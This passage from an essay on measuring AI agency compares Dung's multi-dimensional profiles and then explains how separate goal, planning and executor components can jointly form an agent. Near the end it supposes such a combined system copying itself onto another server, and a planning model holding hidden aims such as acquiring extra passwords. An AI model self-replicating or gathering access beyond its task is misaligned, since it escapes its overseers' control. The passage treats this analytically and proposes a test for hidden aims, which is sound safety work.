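Profiles also make some comparisons impossible. Dung uses five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons) and says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Often neither system does. Suppose a chess engine scores 9 for planning and 1 for directness of impact, while a coding agent scores 4 and 5. With equal weights, the engine's average is higher, at 5 to 4.5. If directness counts double, the coding agent's average is higher, at 4.7 to 3.7, although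 neither system has changed.

This loss is limited, because most practical decisions depend on one or two dimensions. A company's security team could set its cut-off on directness of impact and ignore planning. A legislator who needs a single term in a statute has a harder task and will have to choose the dimensions and cut-offs openly. Dung still holds that a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent, but this minimum is very low. He thinks that all living things and chess engines meet it, and that a thermostat that keeps a room warm when someone opens a window probably does too.

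### When no single part is an agent

All these accounts assume there is one system to assess. *Decomposing Agency* argues that AI may often consist of separate parts. It identifies four things an effective agent needs: goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan and the means to carry out a plan. A person has all four, but separate components can also supply them, joined by software or an organisation. A company's board, for example, makes plans for a legal entity that has a purpose but no mind.

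Suppose an office manager wants to cut the electricity bill by 10 per cent without making anyone cold, and types this goal into a program. A planning model receives the goal and the latest meter readings and returns a list of steps, such as lowering the heating at night and switching off idle servers. A separate executor, an ordinary script, carries out the steps and collects new readings. If the bill doesn't fall, the program sends the new readings to the planning model, which returns another plan.

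| Part | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The goal | Any part in the detailed planning or the switching |
| Planning model | The plan | A lasting goal, and any means of acting |
| Executor | Meter readings and the power to switch things off | A goal, and any ability to plan |

The manager is an agent, but neither of the software components clearly is. The planning model would just as readily produce a plan to raise the bill by 10 per cent, and the executor would carry out either plan. Both have policies, and the planning model may look many steps ahead, but only the combination pursues the lower bill and changes course when a plan fails.

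If the manager goes on holiday and leaves her instruction in the program, the software contains the goal as well. It can carry on without her and looks much more like an agent, although its code hasn't changed. If instead she has to approve every step, the software has little or no direct impact on the world.

The combined system may also be able to copy itself when neither component could do so alone. The planning model might propose running a second copy of the whole program on another server, in case the first one fails. It can't start that copy itself, but the executor can, even though the executor would never have produced the plan.

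Separating the parts may make a system safer, because a planning model with no goals of its own has no reason to seek power. *Decomposing Agency* leaves open whether this would work, because developers might find it hard to train a strong general planner without giving it aims that distort its plans, or someone might add such aims deliberately. A tester could look for these aims by asking the model to plan for opposite goals and checking whether its plans for both include the same unnecessary step, such as obtaining more passwords.

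The division also leaves a gap in any rule that applies to products one at a time. One company could sell the planning model and another the executor, and each could truthfully report that its product is not an agent. The office manager's technician would create the agent by connecting the two products, probably without knowing there was anything to report.
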